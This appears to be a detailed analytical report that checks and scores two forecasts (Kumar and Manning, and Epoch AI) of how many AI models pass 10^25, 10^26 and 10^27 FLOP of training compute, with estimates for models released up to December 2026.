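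The 40% can be wrong without changing the simplified version's count, as long as the portion stays constant. That version starts from the compute of models that developers released in 2023, so the count is the same whether those models used 40% of all AI compute or 10%. But if the portion fell to a quarter of what the forecast assumes from 2025 onwards, there would be 129 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 instead of 164, and 48 above 10^26 FLOP instead of 82.

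A drop of that size is possible if other developers cut back on final runs, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. Growth in reinforcement learning makes such a drop less likely.

### Checking the model against past years

Kumar and Manning compared their model with the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, which included those same years. A good match shows that a straight line and a largest-model share of 5% to 50% describe the past reasonably well. It is weak evidence that the same pattern will hold through 2028, especially as only four models in the whole period were above 10^25 FLOP and none were above 10^26.

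If total training compute grew 4.1 times from 2023, it would reach 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, the first year outside the fitted data. Assuming the largest model uses 16% of that total, the simplified version predicts 14 new models above 10^25 FLOP, with the largest at 8.9 × 10^25. Developers released 17 to 20, and the largest with a compute estimate used less than half the predicted amount.

Most of that error comes from the largest model's share of total compute. With the same total and the actual largest model, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that share is 7% and the formula gives 20 models. The formula also gives a combined 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP for models above 10^25 FLOP. The actual figure was about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, if the three models without compute estimates were of typical size.

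The method for dividing up compute worked well in 2024, and the growth rate was about right. This is encouraging, but one year is a small test, and the 2024 models were already public when Kumar and Manning published their forecast. The test also takes the size of the largest model as given, whereas a forecast for 2028 has to predict it.

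## May 2025: a forecast from investment and the spread of model sizes

Epoch AI published its forecast five weeks after Kumar and Manning's. It projects how much the largest training cluster will cost, converts that into the size of the largest training run, and places every other model relative to that run. Kumar and Manning instead project the total supply of compute and divide it among models. Epoch AI's median forecast is 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030.

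### Six inputs

| Input | Starting point | Median path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment in the largest run | $3 billion at the start of 2025 | $200 billion by 2030 |
| Hardware price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) | An H100 at $24,000–48,000 | Grows 1.3 times a year |
| Duration of the largest run | 100 days | Grows about 13% a year at first |
| Notable models a year | Trend since 2010 | Grows 18% a year, to 162 in 2030 |
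| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | Trend since 2010 | Grows 11% a year, to 11 in 2030 |
| Spread of model sizes | Notable models from 2010 to 2024 | Same shape, adjusted near the top |

Investment here means the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, not the cost of using them for one run. Multiplying investment, price-performance and duration gives the size of the largest run. The other three inputs determine how many models there are and how much smaller each one is than the largest.

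To estimate the spread of model sizes, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the training compute of notable models and recorded how far each model was above or below it. It pooled 15 years of these distances into one histogram and shifted it so that the largest run sat at 1. Keeping the total number of models the same, it then moved models between size bands until the required number were within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, it drew random sizes from the adjusted histogram and counted those above each compute threshold.

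Pooling the years hides a lot of variation between them. Using only 2010's spread of model sizes instead of 2017's can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two.

### From dollars to a count in 2026

The calculation dates the H100 to July 2023, ten months after its release, because developers take time to train and publish models on new chips. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that the chip has a useful speed of about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, equivalent to 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. At $34,000 per chip, the middle of the price range on a logarithmic scale, a dollar buys 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s. After three years of growth at 1.3 times a year, a dollar buys 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

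| Step | Middle of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Largest cluster | $10.6 billion |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 3.2 × 10^10 |
| Useful speed of the cluster | 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Duration of the run | 120 days |
| Largest run | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Notable models released that year | 84 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | 7 |
| Of these, above 10^26 FLOP | 20 |

The calculation assumes that cluster cost grows steadily from $3 billion to $200 billion over five years. For the start of 2025, it gives 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. This is a weak test of the calculation, because the starting cost and the 100-day duration are partly based on Grok-3.

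The 20 in the last row is the difference between the published totals of 10 and 30. Seven of those 20 models are within a factor of ten of the largest run, so the other 13 must be between 1 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That band covers about half an order of magnitude but has nearly twice as many models as the order of magnitude above it. The remaining 64 notable models are below 10^26 FLOP.

The estimate of 84 models in 2026 is worked back from 162 in 2030, assuming growth of 18% a year. Elsewhere in the forecast, Epoch AI gives 140 models for 2030, which would mean 72 in 2026. The two 2030 figures differ by about a year's growth, so they may refer to slightly different dates.

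### Three scenarios

Epoch AI varies three of the inputs to make a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
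| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First models above 10^28 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025 and then stop scaling up, perhaps because AI progress disappoints. One of those clusters, with 400,000 Nvidia chips, would cost about $17 billion. The number of notable models grows by only three or four a year. Linear growth fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth, but exponential growth fits better if the data start in 2000.

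In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and earn trillions of dollars. The scenario also assumes that the fall in the number of notable models since 2021 is due to a reporting delay, so it uses the 25% annual growth from before then. A year-old copy of the database provides some evidence of such a delay, because it shows the decline starting even earlier.

The number of near-frontier models in the aggressive scenario has a less solid basis. Epoch AI set it at 18% of all notable models, mainly to match a July 2024 forecast by its own staff. In March 2025, 13 staff members also forecast investment in 2028 and the number of near-frontier models in 2027, and the scenarios roughly agree with their average. The scenarios therefore looked reasonable to people at Epoch AI, but the staff presumably had the same data in mind.

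The total number of notable models matters about as much as investment in explaining the difference between 61 and 528 models. From 2025 to 2029, the conservative scenario has roughly 290 notable models and the aggressive one about 830, nearly three times as many. The share of them above 10^26 FLOP is also three times as high in the aggressive scenario, at 63% compared with about 21%.

Epoch AI calls the scenarios plausible extremes and doesn't give a probability that the true count will fall between them. It publishes 80% confidence intervals within each scenario, but these reflect uncertainty only in price-performance, duration and the spread of model sizes. The conservative scenario combines low investment with high concentration, which Epoch AI acknowledges would not necessarily occur together.

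### How $3 billion becomes $200 billion

The growth rate that Epoch AI gives for the median scenario doesn't lead to $200 billion. It describes the historical trend as about threefold a year and expects that trend to continue until 2030. Starting from $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, five years of threefold growth gives:

$3 billion × 3^5 = $729 billion

Reaching $200 billion requires annual growth by a factor of 2.3, and reaching the aggressive scenario's $1 trillion requires a factor of 3.2. Threefold growth is therefore much closer to the aggressive scenario than to the median.

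Epoch AI lowered the median from about $300 billion to $200 billion because of a check on electricity use, but this explains only part of the difference. Even $300 billion would require growth of only 2.5 times a year. Spending in the median scenario most likely slows before 2030, although the text puts the slowdown after that date.

The median scenario has its first models above 10^28 FLOP in the count for the start of 2028, which also suggests slower growth than the 4.6 times a year that Epoch AI states for that scenario. At 4.6 times a year, the largest run would pass 10^28 in late 2026, and the first such models would appear in the count a year earlier. If investment grows 2.3 times a year, price-performance 1.3 times and training duration 1.13 times, the largest run grows 3.4 times a year and passes 10^28 around May 2027, which is consistent with the 2028 count.

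The choice of growth rate makes a large difference to the biggest run in 2030:

| Basis | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| A cluster of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s for 184 days at 40% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits to scaling | 2 × 10^29 |
| $200 billion, using the inputs above | 2.6 × 10^29 |
| 1,000 times Grok 4 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Growth of 4.6 times a year from $3 billion in 2025 | 1.2 × 10^30 |

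*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projected the leading system of June 2030, which is the cluster in the top row. For the second row, Epoch AI examined the supply of power, chips and data, and delays inside the hardware, and found that power would probably run short first. The fourth row uses the thousandfold increase in Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, which also projects that the largest models will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The $200 billion figure fits well with most of these, while growth of 4.6 times a year gives by far the largest training run.

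The threefold trend is also a derived figure, which Epoch AI calculated by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in price-performance and duration (4.6 ÷ (1.3 × 1.13) ≈ 3.1). Direct measurements of cost show slower growth. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year.

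Pilz and colleagues still arrive at the same $200 billion. They start from $7 billion, their estimate of the cost of xAI's Colossus in March 2025, after it had doubled in size. At growth of 1.9 times a year, that becomes about $200 billion by June 2030. This is a reasonable case for the median scenario's figure, but it depends on a higher starting cost and slower growth than the scenario uses. It also isn't fully independent support, since three of the paper's four authors list Epoch AI as an affiliation.

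Company budgets have since grown at about the rate the forecast assumed for single clusters. According to a November 2026 item on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Those budgets also cover experiments and running models, so they don't show that any company spent the money on one huge training run. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic, had capital costs of $35 billion. In the conservative scenario, the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion, though that figure counts only the computing hardware.

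### The power check

The scenarios specify spending on one cluster, so Epoch AI checked whether all the predicted models together would use an impossible amount of electricity. It added up their training compute for each year, calculated how many of the best available chips would have to run all year to supply it, and multiplied that number by the power per chip. The total for 2030 was too high in both the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI made the largest clusters cheaper. It took a third off the median scenario's $300 billion and halved the aggressive scenario's $2 trillion.

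After the cuts, training needs about 1 gigawatt (GW) in 2026 and 50 GW in 2030 in the median scenario. AI data centres worldwide had about 11 GW of capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI expected around 100 GW by 2030, based on its research with EPRI, an American electricity research institute. In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), three ways of extrapolating recent growth give 100 to 140 GW, while a forecast of much slower growth in investment gives 60 GW.

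Half of all AI power is probably too high a share for training. According to Epoch AI's summary of the EPRI work, training, experiments and running models each used roughly a third in 2025. The forecast counts only the final training runs of released models, which probably use much less than a third. At OpenAI, these runs made up about 10% of spending on research and development compute in 2024.

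The median scenario therefore requires the share of AI power used for final training runs to rise from less than a tenth in 2026 to half in 2030. If the share stayed at a tenth, these runs would have 10 GW in 2030 instead of 50 GW, and the largest would be about 5 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 2.6 × 10^29.

The largest run would also need about 20 GW of power if it lasted six months. It accounts for about a fifth of the year's training compute, which would take 10 GW if spread over the whole year. Epoch AI's own forecast for the largest run in 2030 is 4 to 16 GW, so even the reduced median looks somewhat high.

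The aggressive scenario requires 700 GW for training alone. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the research organisation RAND projected that AI data centres might need up to 327 GW in 2030 for all purposes. Epoch AI gives RAND's highest estimate as 327 GW in one place and about 700 GW in another. Epoch AI considers the scenario plausible but unlikely. If the lower figure is correct, the scenario needs more than twice the power in RAND's highest projection, so its 528 models are better treated as a ceiling than as a likely outcome.

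### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI changed one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and recalculated the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models near the frontier greatly affects this count for the first few years, because 10^26 is itself near the frontier, but hardly affects it by 2030. The largest run is far above 10^26 in every scenario after 2028, so most of the counted models are well below the frontier.

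The spread of sizes and the total number of notable models have a large effect on the forecast throughout. The total matters more over time, as 10^26 FLOP becomes an ordinary size for a notable model. Investment has a smaller effect, and price-performance and duration have very little.

Investment has a weak effect on the count. For example, doubling the largest cluster doubles the size of every model in the forecast, but this adds only models that were previously between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Developers already far above 10^26 FLOP still count once each.

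Epoch AI says that price-performance and duration have little effect because they are less uncertain than investment. It puts the uncertainty at a factor of 3 to 10 for these two inputs and about 300 for investment in 2030. However, its published investment scenarios range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of only 33. Investment still has the widest range, but by a much smaller margin than Epoch AI describes.

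### Tests on past data

To test the method, Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. Across the four highest compute levels it tested, the predictions were off by an average of 5 models. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, they were off by 8.5.

These are decent results for such a simple method, especially over five years that included the arrival of large language models. But the significance of an error of 5 depends on how many models there are at a given level. The notable-models data has 20 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so an error of 5 there would be a quarter of the total. The error is also an average over four levels, so it's unclear whether the method did worse at the highest ones.

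Both tests also predict the same year, so one unusual year could make the method look better or worse than it is. No model passed 10^26 in 2024, so the tests don't measure how well the method predicts growth above that level. For the tests, Epoch AI extrapolated past growth in training compute instead of deriving the largest run from investment, so the part of the forecast that separates $30 billion from $1 trillion remains untested.

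### Models the forecast leaves out

The forecast covers notable models whose training compute is known or estimated. Of the 324 or more models that Epoch AI thought were above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. The forecast would therefore have included about a quarter of the known models above that threshold.

If the median scenario is right, 10^26 FLOP will be about 3.4 orders of magnitude below the largest run in 2030, much as 10^23 FLOP was 3.7 orders of magnitude below Grok-3 in May 2025. If the forecast missed the same share of models, its count of 235 would correspond to about 900 models in total. The actual shortfall should be smaller, because a run of 10^26 FLOP will still cost millions of dollars and many such models would qualify as notable on cost alone. Runs of 10^23 FLOP often cost less than the database's $1 million threshold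 at the time.

Missing compute estimates could become a bigger problem than the forecast allows for. Epoch AI projects 88 notable models in 2025, 61 of them with compute estimates, and 155 in 2030, 140 of them with estimates. The share with estimates would rise from 69% to 90%, although developers have been publishing less about how they train their models. If both counts kept growing at their projected rates, models with estimates would outnumber all notable models by about 2032, which is impossible.

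The count also excludes post-trained variants, because Epoch AI counts only distinct training runs. A developer could spend more than 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for an existing model without adding to the count, as xAI may have done with Grok 4 two months after the forecast came out.

### The two forecasts on common dates

The count at the start of a year equals the count at the end of the year before, so one table can show both forecasts.

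| End of year | Epoch AI, median | Kumar and Manning, median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 10 | 8 |
| 2026 | About 30 | 24 |
| 2027 | About 80 | 47 |
| 2028 | 140–150 | 81 |
| 2029 | 235 | 123 |

The figures 8 and 123 come from the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model, extended by one year. The range for 2028 is an interpolation between Epoch AI's totals for the years on either side and lies at the top of Kumar and Manning's 90% prediction interval of 45 to 148.

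The forecasts differ by about six models at the end of 2026 and by 33 a year later. Splitting the new models by size, again using the simplified version for Kumar and Manning, shows why.

| | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest run in 2026 (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| New models above 10^26 in 2026 | 20 | 17 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 7 | 14 |
| Further down, but above 10^26 | 13 | 3 |
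| Largest run in 2027 (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^28 | 4.7 × 10^27 |
| New models above 10^26 in 2027 | 50 | 24 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 8 | 14 |
| Further down, but above 10^26 | 42 | 10 |

Kumar and Manning assume about 14 models in every order of magnitude below the largest run. Epoch AI places half as many near the top but far more in the middle of the range. In 2026 these differences almost cancel out. By 2027 the largest run is further above 10^26, so that threshold falls in the middle of the range, where Epoch AI places the most models.

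Of the 26 extra models in the 2027 count, 6 to 10 come from the larger frontier run and the other 16 to 20 from the spread of model sizes. Using 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP as the largest run in Kumar and Manning's formula raises their count from 24 to 30. With threefold growth in investment, the largest run would be about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP and the count would be 34.

For models close in size to the largest, the evidence from 2024 favours Kumar and Manning. At least 19 models that year were within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, whereas Epoch AI's median trend implies about six. But 2024 was unusual because nobody trained a model larger than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which gave other developers time to catch up. Kumar and Manning's even spread probably predicts too few mid-sized models, since for 2023 it gave fewer than half as many models above 10^23 FLOP as developers released. That favours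 Epoch AI's higher count for 2027, although its spread puts as many as half of that year's notable models above 10^26 FLOP.

In the longer run, the total number of notable models limits how quickly Epoch AI's count can grow. It can grow by at most 162 models in 2030, however large the biggest run becomes. Kumar and Manning's formula has no such limit, but its annual count rises by only about nine models for every fourfold increase in compute, so it takes many years to catch up.

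The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, but this is weak evidence for either. Both use Epoch AI's notable-models data, so any missing models or mistaken compute estimates affect both. Their assumptions also differ in ways that happen to offset each other that year. The count at the end of 2027 should be more informative, because the forecasts then differ by 33 models, which is more than the likely counting error.

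## December 2026: the count now and how the forecasts have done

By early December 2026, developers had probably released 45 to 60 models above 10^25 FLOP, about eight above 10^26, and zero to five above 10^27. Both 2025 forecasts for the number above 10^26 were roughly three times too high. The new counts are much less certain than those for mid-2025, because the companies with the largest training runs have since disclosed very little about them.

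### What Epoch AI's database leaves blank

Epoch AI's database tracked over 3,700 models on 26 November 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, up from 3,545 in June. Models without a training compute figure have no value in that data, so they are missing from any count above a given level. Among leading models released since August 2025, the gaps are mostly where the largest runs should be. These are the entries in a table of tested models that Epoch AI published in August 2026:

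| Developer | Models with a figure (FLOP) | Models left blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25), gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10^24) | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.8, Claude Fable 5 |
| Google | None | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| xAI | None | Grok 4.3 |
| Meta | None | Muse Spark |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25) | Qwen3.7-Max |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24), V4 Pro (9.7 × 10^24) | |
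| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2 × 10^24), Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24) | Kimi K2.6, Kimi K2.7 Code |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 (4.4 × 10^24 each) | GLM-5 to GLM-5.2 |

Anyone can download most of the models that have compute figures, and nearly all of those downloadable models are below 10^25 FLOP. The models without figures are already in the table, so slow data entry doesn't explain the blanks.

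Claude Opus 4 also has no current Epoch AI figure, although the mid-2025 list put it at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That leaves three models with a current figure above 10^26 (Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4), all released between February and July 2025. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, and its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November, lists no new record. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, and no known model has an estimate that high.

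Test scores can no longer stand in for missing compute estimates, because models with similar scores can differ widely in training compute. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.7, though GPT-5 used about seven times as much compute. Grok 4 used fifty times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro and scores 147.1. According to DataHub's *All AI Models*, Epoch AI's file has columns for lower and upper bounds, so Epoch AI could in principle record that a model is above 10^26 FLOP without guessing its total.

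### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said it was its largest training run ever and took more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell model, as Nvidia's chief executive said in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. (PC Gamer also describes them as server racks, which must be a slip. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million.)

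A Grace Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. For a 100-day run at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

100,000 chips × (100 × 86,400) seconds × (2.5 × 10^15) FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the length of the run, its utilisation or the number format, so the total could be quite different.

| Assumption | GPT-6 Astra (FLOP) |
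| --- | --- |
| 100 days at 5% utilisation, 16-bit | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 50 days at 40%, 16-bit | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 100 days at 40%, 16-bit | 8.6 × 10^26 |
| 100 days at 40%, 8-bit | 1.7 × 10^27 |

The first row uses the bottom of Epoch AI's assumed range for reinforcement learning, as if the whole run had been that inefficient, and the total is still above 10^26. Separately, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26, so a run larger than any OpenAI had done before should be above that.

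The chance that Astra passed 10^27 FLOP is about even. Reaching that total would take 116 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, or 58 days in 8-bit. Epoch AI's example of what would justify a "Confident" estimate is a developer disclosing that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. OpenAI has disclosed how many chips it used but not for how long.

### GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, is probably above 10^26 as well. Three weeks before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new base" and "a new pre-train", in remarks collected on the web page *GPT 6*. SemiAnalysis described it as OpenAI's first scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5 and noted that it cost twice as much to use as GPT-5.4. Pretraining alone took more than 10^26 FLOP if "scale-up" means larger than GPT-4.5, but may have taken less if it only means larger than the base models behind GPT-5 to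 GPT-5.4.

Nvidia and OpenAI also said they trained GPT-5.5 on a cluster of 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI used this cluster only for post-training and that the run never reached that scale. A month of reinforcement learning on all 100,000 GPUs, at 5–20% utilisation, would come to between 3 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. SemiAnalysis' account is a reason to be careful with the similar statement about Astra, although Brockman called Astra the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, which fits that account.

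It isn't clear that all of this post-training compute would count. Our World in Data's description of Epoch AI's figures defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, whereas Epoch AI's documentation puts fine-tuning in a separate column. The difference hardly mattered when post-training took 1% of the compute, but it could determine whether GPT-5.5 is above 10^26 FLOP.

### Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta

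There is no chip count to work from for the other large developers, but they are known to have had enough hardware. A 100-day run to 10^26 FLOP would take less than 2% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and a run to 10^27 would take 17%. Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^27 in six weeks. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has 1.5 million at Colossus 2 and could reach it in under three weeks.

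One independent analyst infers that Claude Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. The analyst starts from the power that a leading developer could probably have given one pretraining run in late 2025, about 300 megawatts, or 200,000 H100s, and assumes the run lasted three months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. None of these inputs has been disclosed for Mythos 5. In 16-bit arithmetic the same run would come to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the guess is much better evidence that Mythos 5 is above 10^26 than that it is above 10^27. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and if it shares a base with Mythos 5, the two count as one training run. Claude Fable 5.2, which may be another version of the same model, followed on 9 November and scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

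Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, would be above 10^26 FLOP if Google had used only twice the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released 23 months earlier. Frontier training compute grew more than twentyfold over that time, according to Epoch AI's trend. Google could have chosen a smaller model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 seem more likely than not to be above 10^26 FLOP.

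xAI's later models are hard to place for a different reason. Any model built on Grok 4 contains more than 10^26 FLOP, but it adds to the count only if xAI trained a new base. Grok 4.3 appeared in April 2026 and Grok 4.7 later in the year, and the version numbers, for what they are worth, suggest updates. Meta's Muse Spark, also from April 2026, starts a new line, so it is probably a separate run. Meta's last model with an estimate, Llama 4 Behemoth, was at about half of 10^26.

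### The leading Chinese open-weight models

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are close behind the leading closed models in ability. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The Chinese models are much further behind in training compute.

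Models with few active parameters need very large datasets to reach 10^25 FLOP, because training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI's figure of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP implies 36 trillion training tokens. Alibaba would have had to train it on 76 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. Qwen 3.5 Plus has only 17 billion active parameters and would need 98 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, already a very large dataset, a model needs at least 46 billion active parameters to reach 10^25.

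DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is 3% short of 10^25 FLOP. Its 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would fit a model with about 50 billion active parameters trained on 32 trillion tokens. Post-training worth 4% of pretraining would put the total above 10^25, so here too the answer depends on whether "training compute" includes post-training. GLM-5, released in February 2026, has no compute figure but was probably below 10^25, because Zhipu AI released it only seven weeks after GLM-4.7 and would have needed 2.3 times that model's compute to reach the threshold.

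Kimi K3 is the most likely exception. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but the rule uses the number of active parameters and training tokens. Qwen 3.5 Plus uses about 4% of its parameters for each token, and Qwen3-235B uses about 9%. The table applies those shares, and a lower one, to Kimi K3.

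| Active share | Active parameters | FLOP with 15 trillion tokens | FLOP with 30 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 56 billion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 4% | 112 billion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 9% | 252 billion | 2.3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

Only the combination of few active parameters and a small dataset leaves it clearly below 10^25. Nothing in the table comes near 10^26.

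Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had already passed 10^25 FLOP in September 2025, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right. That would make Alibaba the 13th developer to pass it and Moonshot AI the 14th. Probably four developers have passed 10^26 (xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), with Meta a possible fifth, and all of them are American. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

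### The models graded

In the next table, "firm" means a model is above the level on any reasonable reading of the evidence, "probable" means it is more likely than not above it, and "possible" means it could be above it but the case is weak. A dash means the model is very likely below it. The grades also allow for the chance that a model is a post-trained variant, which would not add to the count.

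| Model | Released | Basis | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Epoch AI estimate | Probable | – | – |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Epoch AI estimate | Probable | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Earlier Google runs | Firm | Probable | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Estimate for Claude Opus 4 | Probable | Possible | – |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | New line, Meta's earlier runs | Probable | Possible | – |
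| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | New pretraining run, reports on hardware | Firm | Probable | Possible |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 2026 | One analyst's inference from power | Firm | Probable | Possible |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Total parameters | Probable | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Disclosed chip count | Firm | Firm | Possible |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | Estimate for Claude Opus 4 | Probable | Possible | – |
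| Gemini 4 | 2026 | Earlier Google runs | Firm | Probable | Possible |
| Grok 4.3 and 4.7 | 2026 | Hardware, if xAI trained a new base | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Seven other model lines may be above 10^25 FLOP but are not candidates for 10^26. They are DeepSeek V4 Pro, Amazon's Ergo, Alibaba's later Max models, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Hy4 Preview. All seven appear in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of AI systems on tax work.

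Among earlier models, Grok-3 clearly counts toward the 10^26 total, GPT-4.5 probably does, and Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 (counted as a separate run from Grok-3) possibly do. The 10^25 total starts with the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and Grok 4 is a possible addition.

A rough expected count gives each firm model a weight of 1, each probable model 0.75 and each possible model one third.

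| Level | Firm | Probable | Possible | Expected count | If every candidate counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 33 on the list + 5 | 6 | 9 | 46 | 53 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 5 |

The weights are judgements, but the totals don't depend on them much. Raising "possible" to one half would add one model at 10^26.

The figure of 46 is probably too low, because it includes only well-known models. No published search for the period since mid-2025 is as thorough as the one behind Epoch AI's list. That list has 12 models from the first half of 2025. If developers had kept up that pace for another 17 months, the total would now be about 67. A total between 45 and 60 seems most likely, since several companies have spent those months updating existing models.

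### Scoring the forecasts

Kumar and Manning gave 90% prediction intervals for the end of 2026. Epoch AI gave a median and two outer scenarios.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Best estimate now | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | 51 to 119 | 45 to 60 | Undecided, near the bottom of the interval |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | 12 to 38 | About 8, at most 14 | Probably too high |
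| Kumar and Manning, above 10^27 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | Inside the interval |
| Epoch AI, above 10^26 | About 30 (10 to 80) | About 8, at most 14 | Median too high, conservative scenario close |

The clearest result is that Epoch AI's median forecast of 30 looks too high. Even if every candidate in the tables is a separate run above 10^26 FLOP, the count is less than half of that. Secret or overlooked models could account for some of the gap, but few companies can afford a run of this size, so it is hard to believe that 16 are missing from the tables.

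Kumar and Manning's interval for 10^26 is a nearer miss. The count would fall within it if 12 of the 14 candidates qualified, but that would require including nearly all the weak cases. At 10^25, the bottom of their interval falls inside the range of plausible counts, so it is not yet clear whether the forecast was right. Their central forecast of about 78, from the simplified version of their model, looks too high. Their interval for 10^27 was so wide relative to the handful of developers involved that almost any plausible count would fall within it.

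The forecasts can also be checked against the end of 2025, for which there are fewer unknowns. The simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model forecast 8 models above 10^26 by that date, and Epoch AI forecast 10. Seven candidates had been released by then: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. With the same weights, the expected count is about four, so both forecasts were already too high after seven or eight months.

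#### How much the counting rule matters

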